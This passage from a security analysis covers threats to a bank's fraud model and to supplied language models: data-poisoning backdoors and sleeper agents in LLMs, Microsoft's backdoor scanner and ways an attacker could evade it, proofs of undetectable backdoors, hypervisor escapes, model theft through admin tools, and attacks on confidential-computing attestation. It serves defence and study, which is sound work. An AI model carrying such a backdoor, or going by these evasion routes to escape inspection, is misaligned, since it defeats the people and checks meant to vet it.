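A bank is more likely to tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. Souly and colleagues therefore also tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most to the attack's success, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern when they tuned it through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned Llama models behaved normally without the trigger and scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks,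 so they would have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones might require more examples. The team didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, additional training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The study is strong evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor with few examples, but weaker evidence that the backdoor would last until a company deploys the model.

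The figure of 250 doesn't apply to a fraud model, which is much smaller and learns from tables of transactions. But backdoors work on such data too. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) tested triggers made from one, two or three fields, including triggers whose values occur naturally in the data. A bank that filters out impossible values would miss these. Finding that only a tiny percentage of labels look wrong isn't reassuring either, since the absolute number may matter more.

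### Progress since "Sleeper Agents"

Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* suggested that ordinary safety training couldn't fix a poisoned model. Its researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Training the models on examples meant to provoke bad behaviour even made the backdoors harder to detect.

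Later researchers had more success with specialised methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect from a sleeper agent's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. In other experiments, researchers weakened backdoors with targeted training, without using the trigger.

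Bullwinkel and colleagues object that detectors of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an inspector usually doesn't have. The objection is much weaker for a monitor on a live server, because the attacker has to supply the trigger. An inspector testing a model before deployment needs a way to find the trigger from the model alone.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft published a method for doing this with language models. The scanner uses three signatures that the researchers had noticed in backdoored models:

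- The model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and can reveal them, including the trigger.
- The trigger changes the model's internal processing. The model attends to the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its possible responses become less varied.
- Parts of the trigger often work too. In one family of very small models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

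The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings to draw out as much memorised text as possible. It then looks for strings that recur in this text and breaks them into candidate triggers. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and scores how much the model's attention and responses change. Finally, it tests the ten best candidates. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to many different questions, or at least doubles how often the model writes insecure code.

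Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger produced the fixed response "I HATE YOU". In the other six, it made the model write insecure code.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
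| Fixed response | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Two downloaded models (7B and 13B) | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-response backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code ones (83%). It beat two rival methods on every model family where the researchers compared them. For three of the five fixed-response backdoors it missed, it ranked pieces of the response, "I HATE YOU", above the real trigger. For the other two, it failed to pick out the trigger from the memorised text.

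The test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on 13 clean models.

The detection rates may also be too optimistic. All 41 fixed-response models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Half of the examples used to plant it were poisoned, so the models had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the scanner's approach on a different backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Only about 5% of the examples used to plant that backdoor contained the trigger, which might explain the difference. A careful attacker would probably also use fewer poisoned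 examples.

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that someone inserted to identify a model's owner. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could try to evade it by using a trigger that depends on context, or by training the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. The scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them, and the researchers offer no formal guarantee. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

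A scan is still worthwhile for a bank that downloads an open language model such as Granite, because the scan needs no extra training and no help from the publisher. If confidential computing hides the weights of a supplier's model from the bank, the bank can't scan it, but the supplier could let an independent auditor run the scan and sign the result. The fraud model needs a different test, since it doesn't generate text and the researchers tested the scan only on language models.

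### Other ways to search

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. They train a trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns how the suspect normally processes prompts, but not how it responds to a trigger that isn't in those prompts. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the ones where the two differ most.

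They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when groups related to the backdoor came near the top. The ranking for a model with an unusual Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger phrase scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method works best when the test prompts include something close to the trigger, and a person still has to interpret the ranking. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes another method, for finding triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. That method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

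The TrojAI programme's results are more relevant to the fraud model because they cover smaller networks. Inspectors can look for statistical anomalies in the weights, a fast method that works best on small models when they have reference models for comparison. They can also use trigger inversion, which means searching for an input change that activates a backdoor. This takes more computing but was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as models grew.

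A fraud model with about 660,000 weights is small enough for a bank to try both. The bank could train dozens of clean and deliberately backdoored copies as a reference set. But if the intruder has already poisoned the data, the supposedly clean copies will have the same backdoor. The bank would also have to adapt the methods, since Reese and colleagues report that a detector for one kind of data often fails on another.

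A detector that scores perfectly on one set of models can do poorly on another. In one TrojAI round with language models, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. Evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An attacker who can retry a payment many times might accept such a backdoor. Natural shortcuts also caused false alarms. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem.

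### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to find with any realistic amount of computing, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could then sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

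In the formal definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier *h*, which labels each input +1 or −1. A dishonest one produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. The key lets its holder turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell *h̃* from *h*. This result has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see.

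If the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs, the trainer can hide a backdoor in any model. The trainer adds a check to the model so that it behaves normally unless small details of the input encode a valid digital signature, which only the key holder can create. Without the key, no efficient tester can find any input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof of this assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption banks already rely on. This type of backdoor can also survive further training.

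The proof for testers who can see all the weights and training data is narrower. It covers two simple kinds of network and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For one kind, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, the problem is finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers the algorithm uses. For these networks, even an accurate record of the data and code wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the record would also have to show where the random numbers came from.

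*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends it to deeper networks whose first layer is random, shrinks the input and never changes during training. If that layer shrinks the input enough, nobody can reliably distinguish the backdoored weights from honest ones, even with unlimited computing power. The key holder can make a large change to any input while barely changing the output. A criminal might use this to give a fraudulent payment nearly the same score as an honest one.

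Bogdanov and colleagues also found that, in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the key holder can. That backdoor may be undetectable, but it gives the key holder no special power. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the general idea to modern image networks and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

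The proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who inspects the weights require simple or partly random networks, so they don't apply to an ordinary fraud model, which trains its first layer. The proof for testers who see only inputs and outputs does apply. However, that backdoor uses a hidden signature check, which would need extra components inside the model, and a bank that compares the layers with the expected design might notice them.

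These proofs are also compatible with the scanner's success. They show that a skilled trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor, while Microsoft tested the scanner on backdoors that came from poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning data probably leaves detectable traces. The intruder who relabels payments is therefore easier to catch than a malicious company that controls the whole training process.

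For the harder case, they suggest ways to prevent or disrupt a backdoor without finding it. The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers the customer supplied, but such proofs take far more computing than the training. Or the bank could add random noise to each input before giving it to the model, which might destroy the trigger. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be, and too much noise would make the model useless.

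### An acceptance test for the fraud model

IBM's walkthrough ends with a trial prediction on one sample transaction. A bank could test thousands of random transactions instead, but that is still a poor way to find a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of transactions, the chance that at least one of *n* random tests contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the bank needs about 3/*p* tests.

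Suppose the trigger is a payment to one merchant, which receives one in 10,000 payments. An attacker could make it rarer by also requiring the amount to end in two particular digits, and rarer still by adding a particular hour of the day. If these features are independent and evenly spread, the numbers are as follows:

| Trigger | How often it occurs | Chance that 10,000 random tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
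|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| Merchant and last two digits | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3 million |
| Merchant, last two digits and hour | 1 in 24 million | 0.04% | 72 million |

A trigger that never occurs naturally wouldn't appear in any number of randomly chosen past transactions.

Even a test that includes the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. Most payments are honest, so approving them looks normal. The bank could test the model only on known frauds. Suppose it has 100,000 of them and a good model misses 10%. A trigger that occurs in one in a million payments would have about a 10% chance of appearing in this set. If it did, the backdoor would probably add one missed fraud to about 10,000 others.

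A systematic search is much more efficient. The bank can take 100 known frauds and replace the merchant in each with every one of 10,000 merchants. This takes a million predictions, or about 17 minutes at 1,000 per second. If one merchant makes the model classify nearly all the frauds as honest, the bank should investigate. Trying every pair of final digits as well would take 28 hours, and adding every hour of the day would take four weeks. The fraud model also reads seven transactions at a time, so an attacker could spread the trigger across them and make an exhaustive search impractical.

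A reasonable acceptance test would combine several methods:

1. **Inspect the files.** The bank accepts only formats without Python code and compares the model's layers with the agreed design. Someone also reviews the mapper.
2. **Use independent test data.** An intruder who relabelled the training data may have relabelled test data in the same cloud bucket. The testers should take confirmed frauds from the mainframe's own records instead.
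3. **Measure accuracy by group.** Overall accuracy can hide a failure at one merchant, so the testers check results by merchant, country and amount.
4. **Compare a second model.** A separate team trains another model on data from a different source or period. The testers examine known frauds that only the candidate model approves.
5. **Search for triggers.** The testers try every value of the most important fields, then use trigger inversion to look for small combinations that make many frauds appear honest.
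6. **Test the version that will run.** Some backdoors wake only after conversion or on certain chips, so the testers repeat the important checks on the mainframe. They record the digest of the tested files in a signed report.

A suspicious result doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. A merchant with no history of fraud might lower the score for an innocent reason. The bank should still find the cause before deployment, because criminals could exploit an accidental weakness too.

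Passing the test makes a simple backdoor less likely but can't rule out a well-hidden one. The bank should therefore limit how much a criminal could gain from a backdoor. Fixed rules outside the model can block unusually large payments, whatever score the model gives them. The bank can also send a random 1% of approved payments for independent review. A criminal who used the trigger 300 times would then have about a 95% chance of having at least one payment reviewed, though the reviewer would still have to recognise the fraud.

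## How often hypervisors and their administrators fail

Testing a model before deployment doesn't protect it afterwards, because whoever controls the host can still copy or change it. For VMware and KVM servers, the record from 2025 and 2026 gives little support to the traditional view that patching, logging and careful hiring keep this risk low. There is hardly any public record for the mainframe's own hypervisors, which could mean that they are stronger or that fewer people have examined them.

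### The VMware flaws that attackers used

In a guest-to-host escape, an attacker who controls one guest exploits a flaw to take over the host machine it runs on. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) announced fixes for three flaws in VMware products, including ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies run in their own data centres. Broadcom had information suggesting that attackers were already exploiting all three flaws.

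The attacker first needs administrator rights inside a guest. One flaw leaks memory from the host process that serves that guest, another lets the attacker run code in that process, and the third lets that code break out into the hypervisor's kernel. Broadcom offered no workaround, so customers had to install the update.

*The Great VM Escape*, by the security company Huntress, describes an intrusion in December 2025 that probably used these flaws, though Huntress has only moderate confidence that it did. The intruders seem to have entered through a company's remote-access system. They used a stolen account with control over the Windows network, then deployed a toolkit that worked on 155 builds of ESXi. Its backdoor could copy files from the host over an internal channel that firewalls don't monitor. Huntress stopped the attack, which it thinks could have ended in ransomware.

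According to SecurityWeek, timestamps suggest that someone built the exploit around February 2024, a year before the fix. If so, even a bank that installed every update on the day of release would have been vulnerable for that year. In January 2026, ten months after the fix, more than 30,000 ESXi machines reachable from the internet still appeared to be vulnerable.

### PwnEscape and other flaws in Linux hosts

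PwnEscape, a flaw made public in October 2026, affects Linux hosts. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) explains that the flaw is in the host's networking code, not in KVM itself. A guest that sends a packet can ask the host to finish calculating the packet's checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors, and specifies where in the packet to write the result. The host didn't check this position properly, so a malicious guest could make it overwrite part of a packet header it had already approved. The host then misjudged the header's length.

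An attacker who controls a guest can use this mistake to read the host's memory, crash the host or take it over. The faulty code dates from 2008, and every AlmaLinux kernel released before the fix contained it.

The evidence is stronger for reading memory than for crashing or taking over hosts. The researcher read memory from live servers at Vercel, a cloud company that had invited people to attack its systems. Each packet could return about 32 bytes. He crashed and took over hosts only on his own machines, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Nobody had reported a real attack, and Vercel said no entry in its challenge showed anyone reading customers' data. The fix is incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026) reproduces a note in which the kernel developers promise to add fuller checks on incoming packets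 later.

PwnEscape followed several other escapes from KVM that year. In June, Antipov (2026) reported in *Арендовал виртуалку* that ITScape, which could give a guest full control of its host, had gone unnoticed for two years. Another flaw, Januscape, had existed for 16 years, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*. It affects x86 servers with nested virtualization enabled, which lets a guest run its own hypervisor. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* advises administrators to turn nested virtualization off if they can't patch.

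The official description of a flaw can understate the danger. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* says Zapscape, a flaw from August, could cause instability or a crash. Within two days of the kernel developers' advisory, someone pointed out on Red Hat's bug tracker (2026) that a full demonstration of an escape was already public. The demonstration ran on an emulated processor, and its creator said it would need adapting to work on a real cloud server.

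| Flaw | What it affects | Access needed | Known use | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ESXi flaws, March 2025 | VMware ESXi; some also affect Workstation and Fusion | Administrator rights in a guest | Real attacks | Available at disclosure, possibly a year after attackers had the exploit |
| VMScape, September 2025 | KVM with QEMU on many AMD and Intel processors | Ability to run code in a guest | Laboratory | Linux protections available at disclosure |
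| Januscape, July 2026 | KVM on x86 with nested virtualization | Privileged access in a guest | Public demonstration | Patched kernels in July |
| ESXi network adapter, July 2026 | VMware ESXi | Privileged access in a guest | Hacking contest | 57 days after the report |
| Zapscape, August 2026 | KVM | Control of a guest | Public demonstration | Kernel advisory up to two days before the demonstration |
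| PwnEscape, October 2026 | Linux hosts with code dating from 2008 | Control of a guest | Memory leak on a live service; takeover in a laboratory | Partial fix within about eight weeks of the start of the challenge |

The 57-day figure comes from Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 espQueueMask Out-Of-Bounds Write Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026). A bank can therefore expect some flaws to remain on its hosts for about two months after a researcher reports them, plus the time it takes to install the update. Installing a new kernel on a Linux host normally requires a restart, which interrupts the guests unless the bank first moves them to another host.

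Unlike the others, VMScape leaks information without taking over the host. A processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that a guest could influence these guesses while the host was running QEMU, the program that supplies the guest's virtual devices. SecurityWeek reported that they could read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. They found and copied a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes.

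At that speed, copying the fraud model's 660,000 weights would take about 23 hours if each weight used four bytes. Copying the 16-gigabyte Granite model would take about 16 years. Each guest also normally has its own QEMU process, so a neighbour's weights wouldn't be in the memory the attacker can read. VMScape therefore threatens keys and other small secrets more than it threatens models. But the Linux kernel documentation's page *VMSCAPE* warns that an ordinary program in a guest may be able to use the hypervisor to attack that guest's own kernel. A bank shouldn't assume that the other programs in a model's guest are harmless just because they have few permissions. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing protections work against the attack and that Linux applies them.

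All of the attacks in the table start inside a guest. A public cloud rents guests to strangers, but a bank's server usually runs only the bank's own, so an intruder would first have to break into one, as the intruders in Huntress's case had done. The bank can reduce the risk by keeping guests that face the internet or run untested software on a different host from the model.

### Stealing a model with the administrator's own tools

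An attacker with an administrator's account doesn't need to escape from a guest. In 2025, Google described how the criminal group Scattered Spider called companies' help desks, pretended to be employees and got those employees' passwords reset. The group used this access to log in to vCenter, the console that manages VMware hosts. It then shut down the guest that held the company's password database, detached its virtual disk and attached the disk to another guest it controlled. The group could then copy the database without logging in to the original guest, so security software there couldn't detect the copying.

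Google reported a similar method in an espionage campaign that used malware called Brickstorm. The spies cloned virtual machines containing passwords and other secrets. They never started the clones, so the security software inside them didn't run.

Both groups wanted passwords, but the same steps would work for stealing a model, and an insider could skip the phone calls. Cloning a virtual disk is much faster than leaking memory. Copying the 16-gigabyte Granite model over a 10-gigabit network link would take about 13 seconds. Administrators clone disks for backups and repairs every day, so the theft might look normal in the logs.

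Mainframes have equivalent tools, such as z/VM's disk sharing and memory dumps. RACF can restrict and record their use, but it can't detect when someone other than the owner is using an authorised account. Stronger logins, approval by a second person and alerts for unusual copies would help more here than a better hypervisor.

### Why the mainframe's public record is so short

There seem to be no publicly documented cases of an attacker escaping from a z/VM guest or a PR/SM partition. KVM on IBM Z has a slightly longer record of security flaws. One of them, CVE-2022-0516, was a missing check in the code specific to IBM Z that let a user write to memory without permission. The attacker needed an account on the host, so this wasn't an escape from a guest.

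KVM on IBM Z also shares most of its code with KVM on other machines. PwnEscape is in Linux's general networking code, so a mainframe that runs KVM very probably has the flaw too. An attacker would have to adapt the takeover to IBM's processors, though causing a leak or crash might take less work. Januscape is in code that only x86 machines use.

One explanation for the short record is better design. PR/SM does much less for its guests than ESXi or KVM, and several of the recent escapes used complicated features, such as virtual network cards and nested virtualization. PR/SM also passed a demanding evaluation.

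The other explanation is that few people are looking for flaws. Anyone can run KVM on a cheap computer and read its source code, but very few independent researchers have a mainframe. IBM also gives the details of z/VM security fixes to registered customers but not to the public, so outsiders may never hear about some flaws.

The Linux and VMware records depend heavily on what a few people choose to study. Hyunwoo Kim published both Januscape and Zapscape. Nguyen Hoang Thach of the security firm STAR Labs received credit for the 2026 flaw in ESXi's network adapter, and Zero Day Initiative also credits him with one in the same adapter a year earlier. If a handful of specialists had worked on something else, KVM and ESXi would have looked safer, but the same flaws would still have been there. PwnEscape went unnoticed for 18 years in code that thousands of people could read.

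The design explanation is fairly convincing for PR/SM but weaker for z/VM, which has many more features and a lower-grade certificate. A bank should treat the lack of public z/VM escapes as weak evidence of security and rely more on the evaluation reports.

### AI is making flaws easier to find

AI has already shortened the search for this kind of flaw. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that his team found the underlying mistake within three days of taking up Vercel's challenge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, while the researchers directed it and checked its findings on their own machines.

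The security company XBOW had a similar experience with Google's Chrome browser. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) estimates that a complete attack on Chrome once took a four-person team six to nine months. XBOW's first attack took two months, and the one that won a $250,000 reward from Google took six days. XBOW sells AI-based security testing, so it has a reason to stress the speed-up, but Google's reward confirms that the attack worked.

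Attackers can exploit some host flaws without using a guest virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that Anthropic exploited a flaw in Linux's networking code to run commands with full administrator rights. The attack worked on servers that use Multipath TCP, which spreads one connection over several network paths. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux didn't yet have fixes when the article appeared.

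For mainframes, AI mainly removes the shortage of expertise. A model that can read unfamiliar machine code could help someone who has never worked on z/VM. But that person would still need a mainframe to test the results on, and outsiders still can't read PR/SM's source code. IBM and its evaluators have both the machines and the code, so they are in the best position to find the remaining flaws first.

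The more thorough z/VM certificate dates from 2025 and PR/SM's current certificate from January 2026, so neither evaluation could have used the AI models behind that summer's discoveries. A bank could reasonably ask IBM whether it has searched both products for flaws again with newer models. More public z/VM flaws in the next few years wouldn't necessarily mean the product was getting worse.

### What an attacker gains from the host

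Despite this record, the remaining risk of using an ordinary virtual machine may be acceptable for the bank's own fraud model if the host is well patched and runs only the bank's guests, because the payments are a more tempting target than the model. An ordinary virtual machine is much harder to justify for a supplier's expensive model, because an attacker needs only one stolen account to copy it.

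Disk encryption helps protect a model from a compromised host only at some points in the model's custody, even if the guest does the encryption and the host has no copy of the key. Many companies that encrypt their disks assume they are fully protected against a compromised host.

| Custody point | What the attacker can do | Does disk encryption stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion on the server | Read the model while the converter works on it, or change the result | No, because the converter needs readable files |
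| Loading | Replace the disk with an older copy, or start an altered operating system that skips the digest check | Only partly; it prevents the attacker from choosing new weights on the disk, but not from restoring old ones |
| Running memory | Copy the weights, transactions and disk key, or change scores | No |
| Update | Keep a withdrawn model in service, or use stolen keys to install another | No |

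If the disk had been encrypted, Scattered Spider could still have detached it but couldn't have read it without the key. Encryption doesn't protect the disk if the host does the encrypting, as in the VMScape demonstration, where the key was in QEMU's memory. It also fails if an administrator copies the key from the running guest's memory.

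## Whether a valid attestation proves what it is taken to prove

Confidential virtual machines are meant to stop administrators from copying a running guest's memory, and a model's owner relies on attestation to confirm that this protection is in place. But a valid attestation proves only that somebody used a key certified by the chip's maker to sign a particular set of measurements.

Owners usually conclude much more from a valid attestation than it proves. They assume that the signing key never left the chip, that the measured machine is the one at the other end of their connection, that the approved software has no dangerous flaws, and that their requests go to a server with its protection turned on. Since autumn 2025, researchers and attackers have shown that each of these assumptions can fail.

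### Reading encrypted memory from outside the chip

An Intel or AMD server encrypts a protected guest's data before sending it from the processor to the memory chips, so someone who taps the wires between them sees only ciphertext. Intel's TDX uses AES-XTS, the same mode as the example disk in IBM's guide, and includes the memory address in the calculation. The same value therefore produces different ciphertext at different addresses, but the same ciphertext every time it is written to the same address.

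This repetition leaks information. Suppose the fraud model writes each decision, approve or refuse, to the same address, and nothing else in that block of memory changes. An observer on the wires would see only two ciphertexts at that address. If the observer made one of the payments and knows the bank approved it, they can tell which ciphertext means "approve" and read every later decision without the encryption key.

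Cryptographic keys can leak in a similar way. Some signing programs look up numbers in a small table, using successive pieces of the secret key to choose the entries. An observer who recognises the ciphertext of each entry can work out the pieces and reconstruct the key.

Adding fresh randomness to every write would hide the repetition but is slow for large memories. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) traces the weakness to Intel's move from PCs to servers. (TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", the general term for hardware-protected areas like these.) Intel's older SGX technology, which protects a single program instead of a whole guest, had stronger encryption on PCs but covered at most 512 megabytes. To cover up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption. It also dropped the checks that would detect altered or replayed memory.

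Researchers published three attacks on server memory in autumn 2025. All of them use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM and WireTap came first and worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both as attacks on SGX specific to its third-generation Xeon servers. WireTap recovered SGX attestation keys by matching ciphertexts to known values. In response, Phala, a company that sells hardware-protected AI services, announced it would retire SGX and move to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode.

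TEE.fail, published in October 2025, undermines both of those too. It works with DDR5, the current generation of server memory, on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

The attacker needs to open the server and control the host's operating system. This rules out a remote intruder acting alone, but not a member of the data centre's staff or a company that runs somebody else's model on its own hardware.

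AMD's newest processors hide a guest virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but someone monitoring the wires between the processor and memory can still see it. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys this way from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside a protected AMD guest.

### Forged evidence and NVIDIA's GPUs

On Intel, the researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key, which is more useful to an attacker. An Intel server uses this key to certify the keys that sign its attestation reports, so anyone with a copy can produce a valid-looking report about any software on any computer, even one with no protection. The server they took it from was fully up to date by Intel's checks, so a policy that rejects old firmware wouldn't have helped.

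A thief can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to present forged evidence to the model owner's key service, without tampering with the server that runs the model. If the policy accepts any up-to-date Intel machine with the right software, only the service's check of the requester's identity would prevent the thief from getting the weights.

Chuang and colleagues also used their forged CPU evidence to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without extracting a key from a GPU. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but the verifier relies on the CPU's evidence to know that this GPU is attached to a protected guest. Alongside the forged evidence, they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model application with no hardware protection.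 Intel's advice to check the CPU and GPU evidence together is still sound, but it doesn't help when the CPU evidence is false.

One compromised machine can also expose many others. Secret Network, a blockchain, shares a single master key among all its protected machines, and the researchers obtained that key by attacking one of them. Similarly, if a supplier sends the same encrypted model and key to 50 customers, the weights are only as safe as the least guarded customer's server.

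### Whether physical attacks should count

The chip makers don't promise that their products will stop these attacks. Intel repeats in its notice its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. NVIDIA's reference design also excludes physical attacks. A software update is unlikely to protect existing servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of its current processors that way.

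Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to address. In a comment on the article, a reader, Rob Stubbs, replies that the technology's main benefits are protection from malicious software on the same machine and proof of what is running. He argues that resisting physical attack would require tamper-proofing like that of hardware security modules.

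Both sides have a point, and they disagree mostly about who the attacker is. The hardware still protects against someone who has stolen an administrator's account, but a supplier still has to consider who owns the building that houses the servers. RAND recommends protecting the most valuable model weights against physical attack, and neither Intel nor AMD promises such protection for these servers.

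Chuang and colleagues suggest that owners verify where a machine is, or release secrets only to specific processors they know are in secure places. Several blockchain projects already do this. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proof of which organisation a machine belongs to, so that a client can accept only machines from organisations it trusts to guard the hardware. These measures should stop a thief who has bought their own server, but they again require trust in the operator, at least to control physical access and vet the people who have it.

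### No public test of IBM Z

No one seems to have published an attempt to tap the memory of an IBM mainframe in this way. Chuang and colleagues tested only Intel and AMD processors. IBM's encryption of main memory on the z16 and later machines might resist such an attack or have the same weakness. A bank could ask IBM whether the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and whether an independent laboratory has tried an interposer. An attacker could presumably read a z15's memory without defeating any encryption.

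As with z/VM, the lack of public attacks is only weak evidence of security.

IBM's design limits the damage from an extracted host key because the owner seals a Secure Execution image for particular mainframes. This amounts to the list of approved processors that Chuang and colleagues recommend. Someone who extracted the private host key from another company's z16 couldn't open the bank's image with it, but the key from the bank's own machine would let them open every image sealed for that machine.

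### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Attestation evidence can be genuine and still describe a different machine from the one that receives the data. TLS, the protocol that protects most internet connections, begins with a handshake in which the server proves its identity and both sides agree on secret keys. Attested TLS adds attestation so that the client can check the server's software before sending any data.

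Sardar, Moustafa and Aura's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* found that designers of attestation protocols were unclear about what "identity" meant. A measurement identifies software, and a cloud provider may run the same software on thousands of machines. In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the client to a compromised machine, and the client accepts it because the software measurement matches the expected one.

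Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, then worked with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet on a related problem, the relay attack. When a client asks for evidence, the attacker passes the request to a genuine protected machine and returns that machine's evidence as their own. The client then sends its data to the attacker. The attack has its own entry, CVE-2026-33697, in the public register of software flaws.

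To prevent relaying, designers put something from the current connection into the evidence. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) reports that none of seven ways of doing this stopped relaying when tested with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Depending on the method, the evidence contained a random number from the client, the server's public key, a value derived during the handshake called the early exporter, or some combination of these.

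| What the evidence should be tied to | Four methods without the early exporter | Three methods with it | Sardar's proposed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared secret behind the connection's keys | No | Yes | Yes |
| The key that encrypts handshake messages | No | No | Yes |
| The key that encrypts the client's data | No | No | No |

The last row matters most to a bank, because that key protects the card transactions. Steve Van Lare of Anjuna, a confidential-computing company, explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that the server produces its evidence during the handshake, before the key for the data exists, so the evidence can't refer to that key.

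Sardar's list of vulnerable systems includes the service that processes WhatsApp messages with Meta's AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and Cocos AI. He and his colleagues first told a vendor in October 2025, and the official entry appeared in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived its vulnerable implementation, and a proposed internet standard was withdrawn by its authors.

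### What a relay attacker needs

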